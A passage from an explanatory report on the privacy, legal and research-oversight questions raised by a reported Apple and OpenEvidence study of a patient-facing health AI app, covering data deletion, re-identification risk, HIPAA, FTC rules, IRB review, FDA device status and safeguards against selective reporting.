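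| His iPhone | He reads the answer and can rate it | Press release and ABC News |
| OpenEvidence, within 24 hours | It deletes the question and answer | Technopolis News, citing Apple |
| Apple's study records | They keep the question, answer and rating | Inferred from the purpose of the study |

Apple's press release mentions neither the cloud provider nor the 24-hour deletion. Technopolis News attributes both to Apple but gives no quotation or link. ABC News had comments from Sumbul Desai, but its launch report doesn't mention either detail. The details are specific enough that Apple probably gave them to reporters, but Technopolis News got the list of eligible iPhones wrong, so its exact wording here may not be reliable. The consent form would be a much better source for both claims.

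The role of the cloud provider is also unclear. It may only rent out the computers that run the AI, or it may also act as a relay that hides the man's internet address from OpenEvidence, which would add real protection. The 24-hour limit, as reported, does not apply to the provider. If the provider kept its own logs for a month, OpenEvidence's deletion would not affect them.

To personalize an answer, some part of the system has to read the person's HealthKit measurements. Apple's software could send them to OpenEvidence with the question or add them afterwards. The second option would share less data but would probably give worse answers, because OpenEvidence's AI couldn't use the measurements when it searched for sources.

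Measurements can identify a person even without a name. Five unrelated lab results, each with 20 equally likely values, would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible combinations. Real lab results are related, so the true number is lower, but a hospital employee with access to the same results could often find the patient.

If OpenEvidence does delete everything within a day, a brief breach would expose far fewer questions. With 200,000 people asking one question a week, as in the earlier example, OpenEvidence would hold about 28,500 questions at any time, compared with 10.4 million after a year without deletion. A thief who broke in for an hour would get less than 0.3% of a year's questions, though Apple's own records would still grow all year.

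### What Apple keeps

Under the 2020 policy, the study separates names, email addresses and phone numbers from the other data and substitutes a random code before Apple receives anything. The code links a participant's surveys to her questions, so researchers can compare changes in her trust with the answers she received. This protects her identity less than anonymity would, because someone may still be able to match the code to her. The policy allows other members of the study team, such as the lead researcher, to keep data in identifiable form.

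The Research app has similar rules. Apple says it can't read the contact details people enter there, and that the iPhone itself checks whether they are eligible for a study. The AI study has its own app, so these rules don't automatically apply to it, but they show that Apple already has a way to run a study without learning participants' names.

Neither the press release nor the general policy says how long Apple keeps the data. The policy leaves that to each study's consent form. It also allows Apple to pass data on in some cases, such as a subpoena, a national security matter or the sale of the business. A subpoena could be a serious concern for someone who asked about abortion or illegal drugs. Researchers in the United States can get a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally lets them refuse such demands, even if the government doesn't fund their work. Apple didn't mention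 one when it announced the study.

### Leaving the study

The general policy allows participants to leave any Apple health study at any time. Apple then stops collecting new data, but it may keep and use the data it already has. It also stops contacting the person about the study unless there is a "serious, actionable medical need".

Under the general policy, deleting an app doesn't withdraw a participant from a study. Apple explains that deleting its Research app only pauses data collection, and that people who want to leave have to select the study and tap "Withdraw from this study". The steps may differ in the AI study's own app. A participant who deletes the app after a bad answer could therefore remain enrolled for months without realizing it.

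A third option is to stay in the study but turn off HealthKit sharing. This stops the app from reading new measurements but doesn't withdraw those already shared.

Suppose a woman asks in March whether her bleeding could be a miscarriage, and withdraws from the study in April. Under the general policy, Apple could keep her question. She might find that upsetting, but deleting the data of everyone who leaves would make the dropout problem worse. Apple could address both problems by keeping her ratings and deleting the text of her questions, though it hasn't said it offers this.

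### The promise not to train AI models

Apple promises that "study data will not be used to train AI models". Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers so that it does better on a set of examples. A model can memorize some of those examples and later reproduce them for a stranger. The promise doesn't specify whose models, so on a plain reading it covers OpenEvidence's as well as Apple's.

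The promise covers one way of using the data. Suppose 2,000 participants rate the app's answers about cholesterol as confusing. Apple couldn't train a model on their questions and ratings, but it could still:

- have employees read the answers and work out what went wrong
- instruct the existing model to write shorter sentences
- switch to a different model
- use the 2,000 questions to test the next version

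All of these could improve a product, though none is training in the usual sense. There are also gray areas. For example, an employee could read the participants' questions, write similar ones and train a model on those. The new questions would be based on study data but wouldn't be study data themselves.

Apple's definition of study data may also leave out the AI's answers. Its general policy describes study data as information collected "from or about" participants. That clearly includes the man's question, but it may not include a general explanation of acromegaly written by OpenEvidence's AI. The consent form could settle this by stating that questions, answers and ratings all count as study data.

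Apple is fairly open about wanting to use the results. Its general policy allows it to use coded data "to develop health-related products", subject to the consent form. In the App Store listing for its Research app, Apple says earlier studies contributed to "the development of innovative health products". It also named product development as an aim of the separate Apple Health Study.

This is a reasonable use of research that people agreed to join, but the promise of "no training" doesn't mean Apple won't profit from participants' questions.

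### Why removing a name may not be enough

The man with acromegaly didn't type his name, so a filter that detects only names, phone numbers and email addresses would leave his question unchanged. About 60 people in a million have acromegaly, so if Harlow Falls, an invented town, has 20,000 residents, probably only one or two of them have it.

The date narrows this further. Suppose one in ten people with acromegaly had surgery in the past year. Then

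expected other matches = 20,000 × 0.00006 × 0.1 / 365 ≈ 0.0003

The chance that another resident fits the description is about 1 in 3,000. A colleague who remembers why he was away in March would recognize him at once.

A better filter would remove the town and replace the date with "six weeks ago". About 20,000 Americans have acromegaly, so he would be much harder to find, and the answer would be just as useful. Removing the name of the disease would protect him more, but then the app couldn't answer him. Any filter for health questions has this problem, because the medical details that identify someone are often the ones the AI needs to answer the question.

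Apple's *Improve Health Records & Privacy*, a notice for a different program that analyzes medical records, acknowledges that such filters can fail. Apple removes identifying details before it receives the records, but warns that it may still get some by mistake and promises to delete any it finds. Medical records have labeled fields for names and addresses, so identifying details should be easier to remove from them than from a question in someone's own words.

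Linking a person's questions over time creates another risk. Imagine that, over a year, a participant's questions reveal her state, sex, age, job as a teacher and type 1 diabetes. None of these is unusual. But if she lives in an average-sized state, and the facts are unrelated, a rough calculation gives

340 million / (50 × 2 × 80 × 100 × 200) ≈ 2

Only about two people in the country would match all five. OpenEvidence might never be able to connect her questions if each arrived without a code. Apple would have to connect them in its study records for the research to work, so the risk is greater there.

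Until recently, someone would have had to read all this text and search for matches by hand, but AI has greatly reduced that work. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer personal details such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It could still infer many details after a commercial anonymization tool had processed the comments.

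Lermen, Paleka and colleagues went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their system matched anonymous online profiles with other profiles of the same person, instead of guessing details. In the best result, 90% of the matches it made were correct, and it found 68% of the possible matches, compared with almost none for the best older method.

These experiments used people who had written a lot online, often about their jobs and hobbies, whereas a study participant might ask only 20 short questions about her knees. The attacker would also need a copy of the study data and something to match it against. But health questions contain details that people rarely put in a post about films. AI will also probably get better at making such matches while Apple has the data, so the risk may grow the longer Apple keeps it.

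### Which laws apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US federal health privacy law, protects medical information only when certain organizations hold it. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, organizations that process health claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf.

A company that offers an app directly to the public usually isn't in any of these groups. HIPAA protects a cholesterol result in a hospital's computer, but it generally stops applying once the patient downloads the result to her iPhone and shares it with such an app. OpenEvidence may have HIPAA duties when it handles patient information for a hospital, but those wouldn't extend to a question from a member of the public. HIPAA could still apply if a hospital joined the study team and supplied its patients' records, but Apple hasn't announced any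 such arrangement.

HIPAA also has a standard for de-identifying data, and one way to meet it is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including towns and exact dates of treatment. The man's question would fail that test even without his name. Apple could apply the standard voluntarily, and saying that it did would be more informative than calling the data "anonymized".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If Apple trained a model on study data after promising not to, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. It used this power against GoodRx, a drug discount company, which agreed in 2023 to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising not to. Vague promises are harder to enforce than specific ones, so participants would benefit if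 Apple put the 24-hour deletion in writing.

The FTC updated its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers many health apps outside HIPAA. Companies have to tell users about a breach within 60 days, and sharing data without permission counts as a breach. The rule applies to apps that can draw health information from several sources and that people use to manage their own records. The study app partly fits, since it can combine typed questions with HealthKit data, but whether a research app qualifies is less certain. The rule covers only information that could reasonably identify someone. If Apple considered its coded data anonymous, it might conclude that it didn't have to report a leak, even though the man from Harlow Falls would be easy to recognize.

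Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they don't need to provide a service the person requested. People can ask a company to delete their data and can sue if it breaks the law. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

Washington's law exempts research that follows federal rules for protecting participants. If the AI study qualifies, a Seattle resident who could legally require an ordinary wellness app to delete her questions might not be able to require Apple to delete the same questions from its study. Her rights in the study would then depend mainly on the consent form.

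## Who oversees the research

Apple has said little publicly about who oversees the study. In its press release, Apple did not name a principal investigator (the researcher responsible for how a study is run) or an institutional review board (IRB, a committee that reviews research on people to protect the participants). It also did not give a public trial registry number.

The study may well have an investigator and an IRB. In the general privacy policy for its study apps, Apple says that an "independent third party" IRB reviews the study and that every consent form will describe the members of the study team. So anyone who downloads the app can probably find out who is responsible before enrolling.

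### Sponsor and investigator

A study's sponsor is the organization that starts it and takes legal responsibility for it. Apple is almost certainly the sponsor, though it didn't use the word. It called OpenEvidence a collaborator, which could mean anything from supplying software to helping analyze the results.

Robert Wachter, the San Francisco professor who argued in the press release for a shared tool, is the only outside doctor Apple quoted. Apple gave his university post but no role in the study, and didn't say whether he has any financial tie to either company. He could be an adviser, but he probably isn't the principal investigator, because Apple would have had good reason to say so. When Apple (2025) announced the separate Apple Health Study, it quoted the Harvard cardiologist Calum MacRae and identified him as the principal investigator at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

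The lack of an academic partner is unusual for Apple. When it launched its Research app, Apple said it was running three studies "in partnership with leading academic and research institutions" (Apple, 2019), and it named its partner hospital in 2025. If a university were helping to run the AI study, Apple would probably have mentioned it.

### What the 2025 study's public record contains

The Apple Health Study is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, as NCT06958523. The copy of the entry on Syfrah (2025) lists MacRae and a second principal investigator, Tiffany Avery of MCRA, a firm that advises medical device makers and runs studies for them. FindATrial's *A large-scale digital health study using Apple devices* reproduces the hospital email address and phone number that participants can use for complaints.

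A study by Fitbit, Google's fitness tracker company, is closer in subject. It gives people an AI tool that responds to their symptoms and helps them prepare for a medical visit, according to FindATrial's *Generative AI pre-visit care tool for Fitbit users*. The table compares the two registry entries with Apple's announcement of the AI study.

| | Apple Health Study | Fitbit study | Apple Health AI Usage Study |
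|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Apple | Fitbit | Presumably Apple |
| Registry number | NCT06958523 | NCT07552311 | None announced |
| Planned participants | 500,000 | 40,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| Design | Observational | Randomized | Not announced |
| What it measures | Health conditions and events, every six months | Mainly usability and what the AI writes | Topics announced, but no measures |
| Expected end of main data collection | February 2030 | November 2026 | Not announced |

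An entry for the AI study may not be visible yet. Apple opened its 2025 study on 12 February, the registry received the entry 21 days later, and the entry became public on 6 May, 83 days after the study opened. On the same timetable, an entry for the AI study would appear around 6 February 2027. Fitbit's study started in November 2025, and its entry appeared 157 days later, according to the dates in Syfrah (2026).

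Many leading medical journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, require researchers to register a clinical trial before the first participant enrolls. Their definition of a trial includes studies that give everyone the same health intervention, even without a comparison group. The rule didn't apply to the 2025 study, which only observes people. If editors decided that a health chatbot is an intervention, they could reject a paper from the AI study because its registration appeared three weeks late. But the journals go by the date a study is submitted to the registry, so Apple may have met the deadline even though outsiders can't see that yet.

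A registry entry is also less useful when its outcomes are broad. The main outcome registered for the 2025 study is the number and type of participants' health conditions, across 13 areas from hearing to hormones, as well as events such as falls. Almost any paper Apple might later want to publish would fit that description. An entry for the AI study that listed only "trust" and "comprehension" would be just as broad.

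### Which research rules apply

Private companies have more freedom to experiment on people than many participants would expect. In January 2012, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether emotions spread online. Cornell University's IRB decided it didn't need to review its researchers' part in the work, because Facebook had run the experiment. After a journal published the results in 2014, its editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on consent.

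Apple does ask for consent. Whether a law also requires an IRB depends on several questions.

1. Does the federal government fund or conduct the research? If so, the Common Rule applies, the regulation that about 20 federal departments and agencies use to protect research participants. Apple has announced no federal funding.
2. Is a university or hospital involved? Many of them apply the same standards to all their research, whoever pays for it. Apple has named no such partner.
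3. Does a state extend the rules? Maryland requires all research on people to follow the federal standards, regardless of funding. A Marylander who uses the study app at home may be covered, though the law predates studies that people join by phone.
4. Is the app a medical device? If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and IRB review, and these apply to private companies too.

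Apple's own App Store guidelines require apps that conduct health research to get approval from an independent ethics review board and provide proof of it on request. The apps must also get participants' consent after explaining the purpose, length, procedures, risks and benefits of the research, as well as how they handle data, whom to contact and how to withdraw.

The study very probably has IRB approval, because Apple requires it of every other developer's research apps and would be embarrassed to break its own rule. But the App Store guidelines that contain this rule are a private contract that Apple enforces. Apple could remove another company's research app for lacking approval, but in this study it would be checking its own compliance, and participants have no right to see proof of approval.

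### What an IRB checks

Under the Common Rule, an IRB has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can't take part in the decision. The board has to be satisfied that:

- the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and what the research could teach
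- the selection of participants is fair
- people can give informed consent
- the plans for privacy and, where needed, for monitoring safety are adequate

For the AI study, a good board would ask how often the guardrails miss an emergency and who reads the reports when something goes wrong. It might also question whether the study should cover certain topics. Fitbit excluded people whose symptoms might relate to mental health, pregnancy or sexually transmitted infections. Apple announced no such exclusions, and it could reasonably argue against them because people already ask chatbots about these topics, and a study that left them out would miss some of the riskiest answers.

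Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. The board can consider whether the app might harm a participant, but not whether Apple should later put a similar chatbot on every iPhone. It also has little say over whether Apple publishes the results.

IRB approval is less reassuring if the board is careless. Commercial boards charge the companies whose studies they review, so a strict board could lose business. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had invented a device company and a surgical gel to test IRB reviews. One commercial IRB approved the fake study, while two others rejected it. The sting is a reason to let participants learn which board approved a study, though one case can't show how common bad reviews are.

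### Who would notice harm during the study

An IRB mostly reviews a study's plans. Larger or riskier trials often add a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who look at the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Apple hasn't announced one. A survey about chatbots wouldn't normally need a safety board, but this study gives health advice to as many as 200,000 people, so the case for one is fairly strong.

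Apple's general policy lists adverse events among the information its studies may collect, and mentions outside firms that may handle complaints. Adverse event reports and complaints both depend on someone realizing that the app contributed to the harm. For example, a person who waited too long to see a doctor may never connect the delay to a reassuring answer the app gave two weeks earlier.

Even a clean early record would leave a lot of room for harm. If nobody has come to serious harm after a given number of questions, statisticians can estimate the highest rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence:

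highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of questions

After 300,000 questions without a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, or about 104 serious harms a year at the earlier example's 10.4 million questions. The formula is also valid only if the researchers hear about every case. Instead of waiting for complaints, a safety board could have doctors read a random sample of the riskiest conversations each week.

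### Is the app a medical device?

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for each recommendation themselves.

This puts the two versions of OpenEvidence in different legal positions. The doctors' version could qualify for the exemption, and its citations help because doctors can use them to check the reasoning. The study app can't qualify, however good its links are, because its readers are patients.

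The study app may not need the exemption. The FDA doesn't treat general patient education as a device, even when an app selects information to suit the patient. For some other apps, the agency uses "enforcement discretion", meaning that it could apply the device rules but chooses not to. These include apps that take people through a checklist of common symptoms, list possible conditions and give advice on when to consult a doctor. An AI chatbot can do much the same job, though it isn't a checklist. Under those policies, whether the study app needs the exemption probably depends on what people ask it.

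| Question | Likely position |
|---|---|
| How does exercise affect resting heart rate? | Patient education, so not a device |
| What could cause a headache and a stiff neck? | Possibly a device, but similar to apps the FDA leaves alone |
| Do my lab results mean my liver is scarred? | The strongest case for a device |

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed two of its guidance documents. In the first, on decision-support software for clinicians, the agency said it generally wouldn't enforce the device rules just because the software gives a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate. The second, on wellness products, gives companies more room to offer measurements such as blood pressure from a wearable without FDA review, provided they don't present them as a way to diagnose or manage disease. Neither document extends the exemption for clinicians' software to software for patients,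 but both suggest that the agency has little interest in regulating low-risk health information.

Apple says the study app "is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition". This matters legally because a maker's own claims are the main evidence of a product's intended use. The app probably doesn't become a medical device merely because Apple knows that some participants will ask it for a diagnosis. But the FDA can look past a disclaimer to a product's design and the rest of its marketing. If the app took someone's liver enzymes, calculated a risk of scarring and told them to get a scan, a disclaimer in a footnote might not be enough to keep the FDA from treating it as a medical device.

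The disclaimer does not affect whether the answers are safe or what people do with them. Many participants will probably ask what is causing their symptoms anyway.

If the app were a medical device, the FDA's consent and IRB rules would apply to the study. Apple might need the agency's permission before starting if the device posed a significant risk. Federal law might also require Apple to register the study and later post the results. Apple hasn't said whether it discussed any of this with the FDA.

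### What Apple and OpenEvidence stand to gain

Apple may use the findings in its products, as it has with earlier research. Sumbul Desai, who runs its health work, said in 2025 that studies in the Research app had helped lead to the Vitals app on the Apple Watch and a feature that measures how steadily people walk. There is also weak evidence that Apple is planning a chatbot. In July 2026, a page titled *Apple* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, listed a pledge by the company under the heading "Patient Facing App - Conversational AI". The description below the heading covers only easier access to health records.

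OpenEvidence has a more direct interest because the study tests its technology. It already advertises favorable research to doctors. A good result among 200,000 patients would help it win customers and investors, and a bad one could make it harder to raise money.

Company funding seems to affect published results. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which summarizes medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favorable results than other studies. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Companies may choose comparisons that are easier to win or leave disappointing studies unpublished.

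Apple also has a good reason to want accurate results. If people misread one answer in ten, it would much rather find out from 200,000 volunteers than after putting the feature on every new iPhone. The greater risk is that Apple learns about a problem, fixes it or drops the feature, and tells nobody. Other companies with similar chatbots would then keep making the same mistake.

### The case for letting a company do it

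An independent research group could hardly run this study without Apple. Only Apple can build and change the app, and few others could recruit so many people so cheaply. Apple's three earlier Research app studies had more than 350,000 participants in total. According to AHA's *3 Takeaways about Apple's New Mental and Physical Health Study* (2025), MacRae argued that the 2025 study would probably pick up signals that others had missed, because no earlier study had been as broad or as continuous. He was talking about health data from devices, but having many participants also helps researchers detect rare chatbot failures.

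Speed is perhaps the best argument for Apple doing the research itself. The Oxford trial tested models released in spring 2024 and was published in February 2026, after people had moved on to newer ones. Apple can test a new version of its app within weeks, while a university team that had to apply for a grant and negotiate access might finish after Apple had replaced the version it was studying.

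Apple doesn't have to work alone. Google is working with Included Health, an online care provider, to prepare a nationwide randomized study of Google's conversational AI (Google Research, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Included Health isn't a neutral judge, because it has its own commercial interests, but it has to answer to its patients if the AI gives bad advice.

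### Safeguards against selective reporting

Apple hadn't publicly committed to any of the usual safeguards when it launched the study. The cheapest is a published protocol, which sets out the main questions and the analysis in advance. Suppose the app makes no difference to anything, and researchers compare two groups of participants on 20 unrelated survey measures. If each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a false "significant" result, then

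chance of at least one false result = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Apple could truthfully publish that one result and leave out the other 19. If it had named one main measure beforehand, the chance of a false headline would be 5%, and readers could see whether it had switched to another.

Outside analysts would help with choices that can't be settled in a protocol beforehand, such as how to treat people who stop answering surveys. They would need a contract that lets them publish without Apple's approval. Feng and colleagues took a simpler precaution when they evaluated OpenEvidence: their statistician didn't know which system was which. Apple could do the same when it compares versions of the app.

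Giving other researchers access to the data is harder, because the health questions people ask can identify them. Apple could let approved researchers work inside its systems and take out only totals and averages. Its general policy allows outside researchers to see limited study data if the consent form permits it, but Apple hasn't invited any outside researchers for this study.

The most important safeguard is a promise to publish unfavorable results. Desai said the findings would "help advance the broader scientific conversation", and Apple wants them to inform the industry, which requires sharing at least some of them. Apple's record is somewhat reassuring, because it paid for the Apple Heart Study, whose published paper openly reported how few people completed the later steps.

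Apple hasn't promised to publish all the results or set a date for publishing them. The date matters nearly as much as the promise, because Apple will probably replace the app's AI models within a year or so. It could then publish a bad result as a problem it has already solved, after other companies' users have spent that year reading similar answers.
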